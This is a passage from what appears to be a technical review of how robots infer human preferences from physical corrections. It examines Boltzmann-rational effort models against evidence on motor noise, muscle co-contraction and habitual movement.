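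The robot's behaviour after a correction also makes precision harder to interpret. The arm went to the nearest hole once the person let go, so a participant who had noticed this could release it as soon as it was nearer to the right hole than to any other. That would save effort and might still put the shape in the right place, but the correction would score low on precision.

Wang and colleagues point out a further problem, which also affects the timing results. They treated every correction as independent, although each condition had only ten participants, who made all 461 corrections in one cell of the table. Corrections by the same person are likely to resemble each other, which makes the statistical tests look more certain than they are. Pooling everyone's corrections could also create a correlation between effort and precision if careful people happen to push harder than careless ones,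 even if no individual became more precise by pushing harder.

### When people step in, and when they don't

The researchers expected people to trust the more competent robot and wait longer before stepping in. With predictable and legible motion, people instead stepped in sooner when the robot was more competent.

| Motion | Measure | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|---|
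| Predictable | Time before the first correction | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Predictable | Share of the planned path still to go | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Legible | Time before the first correction | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Legible | Share of the planned path still to go | 4.4% | 16.1% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and react to the first sign of a mistake, but wait to correct a poor one until it is clearly about to fail. If so, the timing of a correction depends on the robot's past performance as well as its current behavior. This makes it harder for algorithms to learn from timing, because the robot's model of the person doesn't account for that past performance.

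The same pattern appeared in whether people stepped in at all.

| Measure | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections (planned failures that people let happen) | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Unnecessary corrections (planned successes that people changed) | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second, which counts against tiredness as the explanation. People had to correct the less competent robot far more often, so they could have tired more with it, but the differences between the robots remained when the researchers left out the first 32 trials. These tests used one rate per participant, so they don't treat trials as independent.

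Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. How often this is wrong depends on both how often the robot fails and how often people miss its failures. In 64 trials, the less competent robot plans 48 failures and 16 successes. At the rates above, people would let about 5 of those failures and 16 of the successes go ahead, so about 26% of the uncorrected trials would be failures. For the more competent robot, the figure would be about 1%.

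The paper reports this share as 4.1% for the less competent robot and 7.1% for the more competent one, so it advises trusting a lack of correction less when the robot is competent. These figures are inconsistent with the missed-correction rates, which also imply about 1,290 corrections of the less competent robot, while the appendix lists 1,411. Swapping the two robots' labels in both the missed-correction rates and the shares of uncorrected failures would remove most of the discrepancy, so a labelling error is possible.

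If the labels were reversed, the missed-correction rates would imply that about 8% of uncorrected trials were failures for the less competent robot and 4% for the more competent one. With either labeling, the lack of a correction is weaker evidence of approval when the robot is less competent, mainly because that robot fails more often.

An effort-minimizing model would instead assume that a person stayed silent because the improvement was not worth the effort of a push. But in this experiment a person could also stay silent because they expected the robot to succeed, and the robot cannot distinguish these two reasons. According to Wang and colleagues, unnecessary corrections cause less trouble because the person is still guiding the robot towards the right goal. However, a rule that compares the corrected path with the robot's plan would treat any difference as a fault in the plan, even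 when the plan would have worked.

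## Variability that is not random error around the best correction

In the Boltzmann model, the rationality parameter β sets how far people's pushes stray from the best one. With a penalty on squared force, the model also implies a particular pattern of error, which researchers can test by measuring how people's forces vary.

### The pattern of error in the model

Suppose that the task reward rises in a straight line with force over the range of pushes a person might make. Let g be the reward that each extra newton brings in each direction. The Boltzmann model then gives:

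P(u_h) ∝ exp(β(g·u_h − λ‖u_h‖²))

Completing the square turns this into:

P(u_h) ∝ exp(−βλ‖u_h − g/2λ‖²)

This is a bell curve centred on the best push, g/2λ. A bell curve with variance σ² has the form exp(−distance²/2σ²), so the variance in every direction is:

σ² = 1/(2βλ)

Since g does not appear in the variance, the model predicts the same scatter around a light touch as around a hard shove. In the earlier mug example, where λ was 0.0025 units per squared newton, a β of 10 gives a standard deviation of 4.5 newtons whether the person means to push with 5 newtons or 50.

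A more realistic reward would decrease on both sides of a preferred height. Vertical scatter would then shrink, because both the reward and the effort term would penalize vertical misses, while sideways scatter would stay at 1/(2βλ). This fits the finding that people's errors are concentrated in directions that don't affect the task. But if the reward has the same curvature everywhere, scatter would still be the same for hard and soft pushes.

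The assumed scatter is also equal in all directions only when measured as torque at the robot's joints. At a single joint, the same scatter in torque corresponds to five times as much scatter in hand force if the person pushes 10 centimetres from the axis instead of 50. There is no obvious reason why a person's hand would be five times less steady when pushing closer to the axis.

### How much people's forces vary

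Harris and Wolpert (1998) based the minimum-variance theory of reaching on signal-dependent noise, assuming that the standard deviation of the noise in a motor command grows in proportion to the command's size.

Jones, Hamilton and Wolpert (2002), in *Sources of Signal-Dependent Noise During Isometric Force Production*, tested the assumption on the thumb. Five people pressed against a sensor at six levels, from about 20% to 70% of their maximum force, which averaged 12.7 newtons. After three seconds the display of their force disappeared, and they tried to keep their effort constant for another four. The researchers fitted this formula to each person's results:

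standard deviation = a × (average force)^b

Scatter would be constant if b were 0, as in the Boltzmann model, and proportional to force if b were 1. The average b was 1.05, and individual values ranged from 0.62 to 1.86. At maximum force, the fitted standard deviation averaged 2.3% of the force.

When the experimenters made the same muscle contract with electrical pulses, its variability stayed roughly constant as force increased. The Boltzmann model's pattern of error therefore fits electrically stimulated thumb contractions better than voluntary ones.

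Steadiness differs between joints too. In *The scaling of motor noise with muscle strength and motor unit number*, Hamilton, Jones and Wolpert (2004) tested four joints in six people. In one participant, variability was 3.3% of the torque at the thumb, 2.2% at the index finger, 1.3% at the wrist and 0.5% at the elbow. Across all six, the thumb's relative variability was on average 3.5 times the elbow's. The researchers' simulations suggest that strong muscles are steadier because they have more motor units, each of which consists of a nerve cell and the muscle fibres it drives.

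A muscle's electrical activity varies much more than these forces do. *Neural Control Adaptation to Motor Noise Manipulation* found that the standard deviation of this activity was about a fifth of the average in both the biceps and the triceps, and grew in proportion to the average raised to a power of about 0.81. In *Normalized Index of Synergy for Evaluating the Coordination of Motor Commands*, the standard deviation ranged from 8% to 25% of the average across muscles and people.

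Force variability grows only approximately in proportion to force, and the approximation is less accurate for gentle forces. *Effects of task and age on the magnitude and structure of force* found that relative variability was higher at 10% of maximum than at any of the stronger levels. Novak, Wilson and Newell (2021) found in *Establishing Task-Relevant MVC Protocols for Modelling Sustained Isometric Force Variability* that the measured curve also depends on whether researchers define a person's maximum as a momentary peak or a force they can sustain.

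Researchers disagree about why variability grows with force. Jones and colleagues simulated 120 motor units and attributed the growth largely to the units switching on in order from weak to strong. In *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*, Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021) built a simulation that also included tendon stretch and the way muscle twitches merge into a smooth pull. In this simulation, noise from the motor units was much smaller than the variability people show, and it did not grow steadily with force. They conclude that most force variability comes from how the nervous system controls force, including how it uses vision and other feedback.

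This dispute does not affect the measurements. But if Nagamori and colleagues are right, scatter should change with what a person can see and feel, so a β calibrated in one setting may be wrong in another.

These percentages also describe fluctuations within a single press. Both thumb experiments filtered out slow drift and left out variation between presses. All three kinds of variation affect a robot that learns from brief pushes.

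### A gentle push and a firm one

Suppose a person correcting the mug pushes straight down on average, with a sideways scatter equal to a fifth of the push. That is much more scatter than the force measurements would suggest, but an aiming error of only 11 degrees would produce it. Aiming errors also produce sideways force in proportion to the push, even if the muscles add no noise.

| | Gentle push | Firm push |
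|---|---|---|
| Downward force | 5 N | 20 N |
| Typical sideways force | 1 N | 4 N |
| Typical excess squared force | 1 N² | 16 N² |
| β̂, with λ = 1 and two force components | 1 | 0.06 |

The two pushes are equally well aimed, but Bobu and colleagues' estimate of rationality, β̂, is sixteen times lower for the firm one. If most of the calibration pushes were gentle, the robot could mistake the firm push for one that its features cannot explain. It would then learn less from the firm push than from the gentle one, even if the person pushed harder for emphasis.

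Forces in this range are realistic. In *A Null Space Compliance Approach for Maintaining Safety and Tracking Performance* (2025), a user grabbed the end of a robot arm four times while it traced a circle, applying forces between 9 and 18 newtons.

The ratio would still be sixteen if the scatter were 2% of the push instead of 20%, because it depends only on how scatter grows with force. If the standard deviation grows as force to the power b, the ratio is 16^b.

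| Power b | Source of the value | Excess at 20 N compared with 5 N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Boltzmann model with squared force | The same |
| 0.62 | Lowest value in Jones and colleagues | 5.6 times |
| 0.81 | Electrical activity of the biceps and triceps | 9.4 times |
| 1 | Scatter proportional to force | 16 times |
| 1.86 | Highest value in Jones and colleagues | 174 times |

Higher relative variability at gentle forces would reduce the ratio. If the 5-newton push had a sideways scatter of 30% instead of 20%, its typical excess would be 2.25 N², and the ratio would drop to about 7.

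β̂ does not detect errors along the intended direction at all. Suppose the person means to push down with 20 newtons but pushes with 24. The mug goes lower than they wanted, and the smallest push that would have lowered it that far is also 24 newtons. The excess is therefore zero, β̂ is as high as it can be, and the robot treats the push as fully reliable. If the feature changes in proportion to the force, the weight changes by a fifth more than it should have.

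Errors in this direction may be common. *The role of execution noise in movement variability* (2004) reports experiments in which scatter was roughly aligned with the last part of the movement, which also counts against the premise that errors are alike in all directions.

The importance of a sideways error can also depend on when it happens. *The Role of Variability in Human-Machine Interaction Experience* (2026), which deals with people physically connected to a machine, treats sideways variation as irrelevant to the task in the middle of a movement but relevant near the target. β̂ penalizes the same sideways force equally in both places.

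Noise that grows with force should also change the best push. In the Boltzmann model, the best push is g/2λ however noisy the person is. *An approximate stochastic optimal control framework to simulate nonlinear neuro-musculoskeletal models* (Van Wouwe, Ting and De Groote, 2022) instead calculates the control policy that takes the least effort on average, given the noise. If the standard deviation of the force were a fifth of the intended force, both along the push and sideways, the average squared force would be 8% higher than the square of the intended force. Someone who took this into account would aim for about 7% less force, and the robot would underestimate how much they cared by the same percentage.

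A direct test of the model would have people repeat the same correction to a robot many times at each of several intended forces, then compare how much their pushes vary at each force. It is hard to make this comparison with freely chosen corrections, because the best push differs from one correction to the next. For example, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* reports that people first stepped in at many different points along the robot's path.

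Wang and colleagues found that the effort in their participants' corrections did not follow a bell curve (p < 0.001), but this is only weak evidence against the model. They pooled different people's corrections of different faults, and their measure of effort cannot fall below zero, so the results could be lopsided even if each person's errors around each best push followed a bell curve.

### Errors that carry over to the next push

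Some errors arise while the brain is preparing a movement (planning noise) and others while the body carries it out (execution noise). Van der Vliet, Frens and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Differences in Motor Noise and Adaptation Rate Are Optimally Related*, use a model that separates the two over a series of reaches:

x[n+1] = A·x[n] − B·e[n] + planning noise

y[n] = x[n] + execution noise

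On reach n, the person aims at angle x[n], moves at angle y[n] and sees an error e[n]. The number A is the fraction of the aim that lasts until the next reach, and the adaptation rate B is the fraction of the error the person corrects. Planning noise changes the aim, so it carries over to later reaches. Execution noise affects only one reach, unless the person reacts to the error it caused.

In the paper's illustrations, A is 0.98. With that value, planning noise of only 0.2 degrees per reach would build up to a standard deviation of about 1 degree if the person could not see their errors.

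This is a problem for a robot that treats each push as independent evidence, as Losey and colleagues' model does. Suppose someone means to push with 20 newtons and their pushes have a standard deviation of 4 newtons. If the errors are independent, the average of 16 pushes has a standard deviation of 1 newton. If half of the variance comes from a planning error that stays the same across all the pushes, the average has a standard deviation of 2.9 newtons, and further pushes would hardly reduce it.

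It is uncertain how much of people's movement variability comes from planning. *The role of execution noise in movement variability* reports that planning noise could not explain the observed scatter, but that noise in the size and duration of motor commands could. It concludes that this execution noise accounts for at least a large proportion of variability. But van der Vliet and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys that link variation in the activity of the brain's planning areas to variation in movement.

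The brain can also make a consistent planning error when it converts a target's location into a motor command, as when people regularly miss a target because they cannot see their hand (van Beers, 2009). *Random walk of motor planning in task-irrelevant dimensions* (van Beers, Brenner and Smeets, 2012) describes how planning can also drift in a random walk, in which each error adds to the last, in directions that don't affect the task.

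If pushes drift in the same way, a person who cares only about the mug's height might push slightly to the left several times in a row, then slightly to the right. A robot with a feature for sideways position could mistake the first few pushes for a preference for the left.

Other errors come from perception. When primates followed a moving target with their eyes, errors in judging its motion accounted for nearly 92% of the variance in their eye movements, according to *A sensory source for motor variation*. Pushing a robot is a very different task, but people also have to judge by eye where the mug is. Someone who misjudges its height by 2 centimetres may choose the right push for the height they see. Changing β would not describe this error properly, because the person chose well based on wrong information.

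### Variability that may help people learn

Wu and colleagues (2014) proposed that some variability is useful because trying slightly different movements helps people learn. In their experiment, people whose movements varied more adapted faster to forces from a robotic handle. But van der Vliet and colleagues point out that a later meta-analysis of adaptation experiments did not support this link.

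Researchers suspected that noise in aim and noise in execution have opposite effects on how much people should correct. Someone whose aim tends to wander should correct a large share of each error, because the error is good evidence that the aim is off. Someone whose execution is erratic should correct less, because much of the error will not recur. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, works on the same principle.

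In one study, 69 people each made 900 reaches of 10 centimetres. On some reaches the cursor disappeared, and on others it moved at an angle of up to 9 degrees from the hand's direction. People with more planning noise adapted faster (a regression coefficient of 0.44), and people with more execution noise adapted more slowly (−0.39). People's actual adaptation rates correlated at 0.54 with the rates a Kalman filter would give for them.

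This could explain why earlier results conflicted, but it does not show that people vary their movements in order to learn. They may adjust how much they learn to suit the noise they already have. The researchers also estimated noise and adaptation from the same reaches with the same model, so a mistake in one estimate could affect the others.

People might explore more deliberately with an unfamiliar robot. Someone who doesn't know how stiff the arm is could try 5 newtons, see that the mug barely moves, and then push with 20. With the rule θ = 2λd and the values used earlier, the robot would infer a weight of 0.5 from the first push and 2 from the second, even though the person's preference had not changed. A low β would reduce the influence of the trial push, but also that of the corrections that followed. To treat both correctly, the robot would have to increase β as the person got to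 know it.

### One β for everybody

Using one fixed β for pushes of every size would make the robot learn too little from gentle pushes and too much from firm ones, whereas estimating β̂ from each push makes it discount the firm ones. Suppose a designer fits β to equal numbers of the 5-newton and 20-newton pushes from the earlier example. The average excess is 8.5 N², so the fitted β is 8.5 times too low for the gentle pushes and almost twice as high as it should be for the firm ones.

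Fitting a separate β for each person would account for some differences between people, but people can also differ in how their steadiness depends on force, as two of Jones and colleagues' participants did. The standard deviations below come from the lines fitted to their results and are given as percentages of each person's maximum force.

| Participant | Power b | Standard deviation at 20% of maximum | Standard deviation at 70% of maximum |
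|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.86 | 0.23% | 2.3% |
| Fourth | 0.62 | 0.32% | 0.69% |

The second participant was steadier than the fourth at 20% of maximum force but much less steady at 70%. Since β is inversely proportional to variance, the second participant's β would be about twice the fourth's at the lighter force, but less than a tenth of it at the heavier one.

The right β also depends on which part of the body pushes. Hamilton and colleagues found a 3.5-fold difference in relative variability between thumb and elbow, which is a 12-fold difference in variance. The same person might therefore need very different values of β for a nudge with the thumb and a push with the forearm.

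*Effects of task and age on the magnitude and structure of force* reports that force varied more, relative to its size, in older adults than in younger adults. A β fitted to young volunteers would therefore make a robot too confident about an older person's corrections. If the robot instead estimated β̂ from each push, it might discount many corrections the person intended.

People differ in their habitual errors as well as in their steadiness. Edraki and colleagues' participants each tended to repeat their own pattern of unintended pushes from lap to lap. Modeling such a person with a low β would treat their pushes as erratic, although they are partly predictable. A robot would do better to learn the pattern and subtract it.

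Robots can already adapt some models of movement to an individual. In *Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation to Account for Robot Accuracy and Speed Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm guided a person's reaches and updated its model of that person after each one. The model was Fitts's law, which relates a movement's duration to its distance and required accuracy. The experiment had one participant, and the robot learned about speed and accuracy, not force. A similar model for corrections would have to estimate how a person's scatter grows with force, how much of their error carries over and whether they tend to miss to one side. Someone who corrects a robot only a few times a day may not provide enough data for this.

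## Co-contraction, the effort a robot cannot feel

A robot can measure how much a person's pushes vary, but it cannot measure the effort of co-contraction, because the opposing muscles pull against each other and their forces cancel inside the arm.

### Forces subtract and stiffnesses add

Suppose someone pushes a robot by bending their elbow with a net torque of 10 newton-metres. The biceps and triceps can produce this in many ways, including these two:

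| | Relaxed arm | Tense arm |
|---|---|---|
| Torque from the biceps | 12 | 22 |
| Torque from the triceps, in the opposite direction | 2 | 12 |
| Net torque, which the robot measures | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of squared muscle torques | 148 | 628 |

The effort penalty λ‖u_h‖² is the same for both arms, even though the tense arm's squared muscle effort is more than four times as large.

The extra work makes the elbow stiffer. Hogan (1984), in *Adaptive Control of Mechanical Impedance by Coactivation of Antagonist Muscles*, explains that the torques of opposing muscles subtract, but their stiffnesses add. If something knocks the elbow further into a bend, the biceps shortens and pulls less, while the triceps stretches and pulls more. Both changes help straighten the elbow. Suppose the knock changes each muscle's torque by 10%. The net torque drops from 10 to 8.6 newton-metres in the relaxed arm and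 from 10 to 6.6 in the tense arm, so the relaxed arm resists the knock with 1.4 newton-metres and the tense arm with 3.4.

Real joints don't follow this sum exactly. At the wrist, Milner, Cloutier and colleagues (1995) found less stiffness during maximal co-contraction than they expected from measurements of each muscle group working alone, because people activated the muscles less when tensing both groups. Co-contraction can still make a joint four to seven times as stiff, according to evidence cited by Berret and Jean in *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*.

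### Why people brace

Co-contraction uses energy without moving anything, so Hogan looked for what people might gain from it. He considered a forearm held upright, which tends to topple like a broom balanced on a palm. In his model, the forearm moves according to:

Iθ̈ = T(u_b − u_t) − K(u_b + u_t)θ + mgl sin θ − Bθ̇

Here θ is the forearm's angle from upright, and u_b and u_t are the activations of the biceps and triceps, from zero to one. Their difference sets the torque, and their sum sets the stiffness. The term mgl sin θ is gravity's toppling effect, I is the forearm's inertia, B is its damping, and T and K are constants. The person minimizes squared activation plus a penalty on squared deviation from upright, without feedback.

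Without disturbances, the best policy is to relax completely, since a perfectly balanced forearm never starts to fall. But any disturbance would topple a relaxed forearm. When Hogan added a small random disturbance, the best policy was to activate both muscles equally, at a level above mgl/2K, the level at which their combined stiffness just offsets gravity. With the arm measurements that Berret and Jean use, the minimum stiffness is 3.0 newton-metres per radian for an empty hand and 10.8 for a hand holding a 2.3-kilogram weight.

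Hogan tested the prediction by recording the biceps and triceps of two people while they tried to relax as far as each posture allowed. When they held a weight of about that size above a raised forearm, both muscles were active, and the biceps worked about as hard as it did to hold the empty forearm horizontal. Hogan could not rule out that the muscles were alternating very quickly. Gripping the weight might also have caused the tension, since making a fist tends to tense muscles up the arm and into the trunk. Hogan replies that a firm grip would be little use on a loose arm. Either way, this matters for corrections because people often have to grip a robot to correct it.

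Better evidence comes from experiments in which a robot made the hand itself unstable. Burdet and colleagues introduced the method in 2001, and *Impedance Control Balances Stability With Metabolically Costly Muscle Activation* (Franklin, So and colleagues, 2004) extended it to different degrees of instability. Five people reached 25 centimetres straight ahead while holding a robotic handle. Whenever the hand strayed to one side, the robot pushed it further that way, with a force of 200 to 500 newtons per metre of deviation. At 300 newtons per metre, a hand 1 centimetre off course receives a 3-newton push. People could not prepare an opposing force, because they didn't know which way they would stray.

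At first the robot threw participants' hands far off course, but with practice they reached almost straight again. The experimenters then measured arm stiffness by briefly displacing the hand halfway through some reaches. Sideways stiffness had increased with the strength of the robot's push, by about enough to cancel the push, while forward stiffness had hardly changed. The force on the handle varied more from one reach to the next than in ordinary reaching, but its average was not significantly different, so a robot that recorded only average force would not have detected the adaptation.

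People seem to set this tension in advance. According to Berret and Jean, participants in the earlier experiments kept tensing their muscles on reaches where the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing.

Franklin and colleagues' results also suggest that people avoid unnecessary bracing. Two participants initially stiffened their arms both sideways and forwards, so the experimenters gave them another 200 practice reaches with each strength of push. Forward stiffness, which did not help against the robot, then fell by 49%, while sideways stiffness fell by only 13%. The researchers interpret this as a balance between stability and metabolic energy, but say muscle stress or neural activity could replace energy in their explanation. The two participants needed several hundred reaches to make this change, far more practice than most people will have before they correct a robot.

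### Bracing for accuracy

A steady robot can also cause people to brace if the task demands precision. Gribble, Mullin and colleagues (2003), in *Role of Cocontraction in Arm Movement Accuracy*, had 16 people point at targets 15 centimetres away, with radii of 5, 30 or 45 millimetres. Every movement had to take about 475 milliseconds, so people could not slow down to be more accurate.

To estimate co-contraction, the researchers expressed each muscle's EMG as a share of its highest value in the experiment, then took the smaller share in each opposing pair. If one muscle was at 30% and its opponent at 10%, co-contraction was 10%. Co-contraction was higher for the smallest target than for the largest, by 5 to 15% of its average level. Muscle activity just after the movement differed between the two targets by 10 to 50%, and the pointing error was about half as large for the smallest. Over the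 240 movements, co-contraction declined by 10 to 50%, even though the main bursts of muscle activity did not get weaker.

This experiment varied the target, not the tension, so it does not prove that tension made people more accurate. Missenard tested this more directly in an experiment that Berret and Jean describe. People turned their forearm 40 degrees to a target 5 degrees wide. When asked to raise their co-contraction from about 20% to about 80%, they could make the movement in 400 milliseconds instead of 475 with no apparent loss of accuracy.

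Tensing more muscle can improve accuracy even though muscle noise grows with force, because stiffness can grow faster than noise. Suppose each muscle in the opening example has independent noise equal to 2% of its torque. Tensing the elbow then roughly doubles the noise in the net torque, from 0.24 to 0.50 newton-metres, but increases stiffness by a factor of 2.4. The tense elbow's position therefore varies about 15% less, and the elbow also resists outside disturbances much better.

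### Optimal for a different cost

Co-contraction is hard to explain with models that minimize muscle effort and leave out noise. Nothing knocks the arm off course in such a model, so tensing opposing muscles has no benefit. Optimal feedback control includes noise, but its standard versions also predict little co-contraction, because correcting an error with one muscle takes less effort than keeping two muscles tense, provided the brain has a good estimate of where the arm is. Berret and Jean argue that this estimate may come too late or be too poor when a movement is very fast or the environment is unstable.

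For this reason their own model, described earlier, leaves out feedback altogether instead of simulating the delay. The person plans for noise in advance by minimizing a cost such as:

C = ∫uᵀu dt + q × (variance of the final position)

The list u contains the muscle activations, and q is the penalty on scatter. Stiffness becomes worthwhile because it reduces scatter.

In one simulation, an arm with six muscles reached through a weaker version of Burdet and colleagues' unstable field, at 40 newtons per metre.

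| Penalty on scatter, q | Noise | Muscle effort | Sideways scatter | Sideways stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | 0.04 | 4.5 cm | 28 N/m |
| 10,000 | Normal | 1.21 | 0.9 cm | 51 N/m |
| 10,000 | Doubled | 2.13 | 1.1 cm | 57 N/m |

Someone who cares about accuracy should therefore tense their muscles, and tense them more when noise increases. This is consistent with the idea that people move optimally, but not with the idea that they minimize effort alone, since the accurate reach took 30 times the effort of the inaccurate one.

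The model's simulated arm stiffened forwards as well as sideways, unlike the arms of most of Franklin and colleagues' participants, though a simpler version without muscles stiffened in the right direction. Berret and Jean also had to adjust the penalty on scatter to reproduce Missenard's results, setting q to 50 for people's normal movements and to 500 for their tense ones. This shows that the model can produce both, but predicting one from the other would have been stronger evidence.

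Someone who believes that people minimize effort could reply that the inaccurate reach would often miss the target, so effort should be compared only among ways of moving that succeed despite the noise. *Antagonistic co-contraction can minimize muscular effort in systems with uncertainty* supports this reply with simulations of a pendulum driven by two opposing muscles. The simulated controller minimized only effort, yet it tensed both muscles for some tasks because relying on corrections alone would have taken more effort. The co-contraction index was 2.8% with immediate feedback and 30% with delayed feedback, compared with about 1% for controllers that could not set tension in advance.

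So people who brace might still be minimizing muscular effort, if the total includes the effort of the corrections that bracing lets them avoid. But this doesn't help a robot that uses λ‖u_h‖², because the robot measures 10 newton-metres from the tense arm whether or not the tension saves effort overall.

*Co-contraction embodies uncertainty* (Berret, Verdel and colleagues, 2024) extends the model from noise inside the body to random disturbances from the environment. For a person with a hand on a robot, an unexpected movement of the robot's arm is one such disturbance.

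### How well people control their tension

Both explanations assume that people can choose among muscle patterns that produce the same force. In *Control limitations in the null-space of the wrist muscle system*, Lee, Eden and colleagues (2024) tested this in ten people by fixing each person's wrist to a handle and recording four muscles. These muscles produce force in two dimensions, flexing and extending the wrist or tilting it sideways, which leaves two dimensions in which muscle activity can change without changing the net force.

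A cursor showed participants their position in those two dimensions, and they had to move it to a target while keeping the force on the handle close to zero. The first target matched each person's natural way of stiffening the wrist. Whenever someone succeeded in at least eight of ten attempts, the target moved by 5 degrees, so reaching its centre required a slightly different mix of muscles.

In 80 attempts, four people never got past the first target and another four got no further than the third. The first three targets were close enough together to reach with the same natural pattern, so only two people showed they could consistently change that pattern. Longer practice might have helped, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which people had more success using muscles from the whole arm.

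People did better when they only had to vary how much they tensed. In a second session, they pressed in a given direction while raising their natural co-contraction to a set level. Most could do both at once, although some directions were harder. When the required tension was low, most failures came from tensing too much.

People correcting a robot are therefore unlikely to use the muscle pattern that takes the least effort. They can probably brace more or less firmly, but they may not be able to find a mix of muscles that takes less effort, or to press gently without some unnecessary tension.

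### When bracing looks like a preference

Suppose someone rests a hand on a robot arm and wants the arm to stay where it is, but the robot's plan moves it 2 centimetres. If the hand has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, it resists with 2 newtons. If the person has tensed up and the stiffness is 300 newtons per metre, it resists with 6 newtons. The person's aim is the same in both cases, and they may not have meant to push.

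In the earlier mug example, a push of 20 newtons implied a reward weight of 2. By the same rule, the robot would infer a weight of 0.2 from the relaxed hand and 0.6 from the braced one.

A compliant robot reduces this error because it gives way. Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and its target is 3 centimetres from where the person wants it. The relaxed hand again produces 2 newtons, but the braced hand now produces 3.6 newtons instead of 6. The robot would still infer a preference almost twice as strong from the braced hand as from the relaxed one.

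Bracing can also make a robot learn too little. If someone pushes the mug down while their hand resists the arm's sideways movement, Bobu and colleagues' method counts the sideways force as wasted effort. With λ set to 1 and two force components, 2 newtons of sideways resistance give a β̂ of 0.25, while 6 newtons give 0.028. The robot would be more likely to ignore the braced person's correction, even with the same downward push.

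The force depends on where the robot goes, so these errors don't average out like random noise. The resisting forces roughly cancel if the arm sways evenly to both sides of where the person wants it, but if it stays on one side, the robot receives the same misleading evidence at every time step. An erratic robot could make this worse by causing people to brace, treating the extra force as a strong preference, and then changing its path in a way that surprises them again.

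Practice would change the robot's estimates too. If practice halved a person's hand stiffness from 300 newtons per metre, as it halved the forward stiffness of Franklin and colleagues' two participants, a 2-centimetre displacement would produce 3 newtons of force instead of 6. The robot would then estimate that the person cared half as much, although they had only become more practised.

Bracing can still carry information about what a person cares about. Gribble and colleagues' participants tensed more when accuracy mattered, so a person who stiffens as the mug nears the edge of a table may care more about its position there. But Franklin and colleagues' participants stiffened in response to instability, even though their goal had not changed. A robot that treated stiffness as a sign of importance would have to work out whether a need for accuracy or instability had caused it.

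### Separating bracing from pushing

If the robot knew how stiff the hand was, it could calculate from the force where the person wanted the hand to be, as Hermus and colleagues did for people turning a crank. An error in the stiffness would cause an error in that position. If the robot used 200 newtons per metre for the braced hand instead of 300, it would estimate that the intended position was 3 centimetres away instead of 2.

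Measuring stiffness takes many repetitions. To estimate it at one point in the movement, Franklin and colleagues used 160 reaches for each force field and displaced the hand in 80 of them, in eight directions. A correction may happen only once, and jolting the person's hand during it would disturb the correction and might cause more bracing.

An estimate from earlier in the task may also be out of date. Berret and Jean cite measurements in which elbow stiffness ranged from 2 to 20 newton-metres per radian during forearm movements. Stiffness was lowest near top speed and increased as the hand approached the target.

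EMG is better suited to brief corrections because it follows muscle activity from moment to moment. It could distinguish the two arms in the opening example, since both muscles are much more active in the tense one. Converting the recordings into stiffness is harder. Gribble and colleagues point out that their measure ignores differences in muscle strength and leverage, as well as any muscles they did not record, and that the relationship between EMG and force has been established for a still arm but not fully for a moving one. EMG is therefore more reliable for detecting an increase in tension than for measuring stiffness in newtons per metre.

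Measuring co-contraction also requires electrodes and calibration. Before the main task, Lee and colleagues' participants pressed as hard as they could in 16 directions, twice, and then made six rounds of gentler presses at 17 levels and directions. This calibration covered four muscles at one joint, whereas a correction can involve the whole arm. Their results suggest a possible shortcut, however. If people mostly stiffen a joint in one natural pattern, a robot that has learned a person's pattern may be able to estimate how much they are bracing from a few muscles.

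Even an accurate measurement of bracing would not show whether the person meant it as a correction. Someone might stiffen their arm to stop the robot from lifting the mug higher. If the robot subtracted all the force that came from stiffness, it would discard that correction. A more cautious approach would keep the direction of the force as evidence but rely less on its size when EMG shows that the person's muscles are tense.

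## Habit and the pull of earlier movements

Reward inference treats each push as a fresh choice that depends on what the person wants and what the robot is doing. But people often move in a certain way because they have moved that way before. A habit, in this sense, is a movement or muscle pattern that persists even when another would now cost less. The word covers at least three things, which affect a robot differently:

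- Reusing a muscle pattern: a person keeps activating muscles in the usual proportions after the effects of those muscles have changed. The hand may still produce the right force, so a robot's sensors would not detect this.
- Bias towards recent movements: the hand sets off partly in a direction, or along a curve, that suited earlier movements. This changes the force that the robot measures.
- Settling for a nearby solution: a person improves the way they already do a task but doesn't find a very different way that takes less effort.

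### Muscles that stopped working

Researchers can test whether people choose muscle patterns to save effort by changing what the muscles do. De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, did this at the wrist in four experiments with 15 people, including two of the researchers. Each person had a hand fixed in a frame and pressed against the frame to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of 16 targets around it. Reaching a target took 22.5 newtons of force.

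The experimenters recorded EMG from five wrist muscles while people pressed in each direction. They then calculated a "pulling vector" for each muscle, the direction and strength of the force it adds when fully active. Multiplying each vector by the muscle's current activity and adding up the results closely reproduced the real force, so they could drive the cursor from the muscle recordings instead of the force sensor. People's muscle patterns stayed similar after this switch. The experimenters could then simulate a change in a muscle by editing its vector.

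In the first experiment, the researchers set the vector of one extensor muscle to zero for six people, so that activating it no longer moved the cursor. Someone minimizing effort would stop using that muscle and rely on the ones on either side. Instead, the muscle's activity rose to 2.87 times its earlier level and did not fall significantly over 768 trials, or about an hour and a half. The participants had kept their usual muscle patterns and changed the size and direction of the force they produced.

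An invented example shows how wasteful this can be. Suppose the cursor needs 10 newtons of force towards the target. One muscle pulls straight towards the target and two others pull at 60 degrees to either side, so each newton from a side muscle adds only half a newton towards the target.

| | Middle muscle | Each side muscle | Sum of squared muscle forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6.7 N | 3.3 N | 67 |
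| Middle muscle disconnected, least effort | 0 N | 10 N | 200 |
| Middle muscle disconnected, usual pattern scaled up | 20 N | 10 N | 600 |

Both of the last two patterns reach the target, but the habitual one takes three times the squared effort.

The second experiment made one muscle's effect on the cursor unusually noisy. Someone trying to reduce noise would shift the work to the steadier muscles beside it. The six participants did not significantly change how much they used the noisy muscle, even though the noise interfered with their aim. They used its neighbours only about 3% more.

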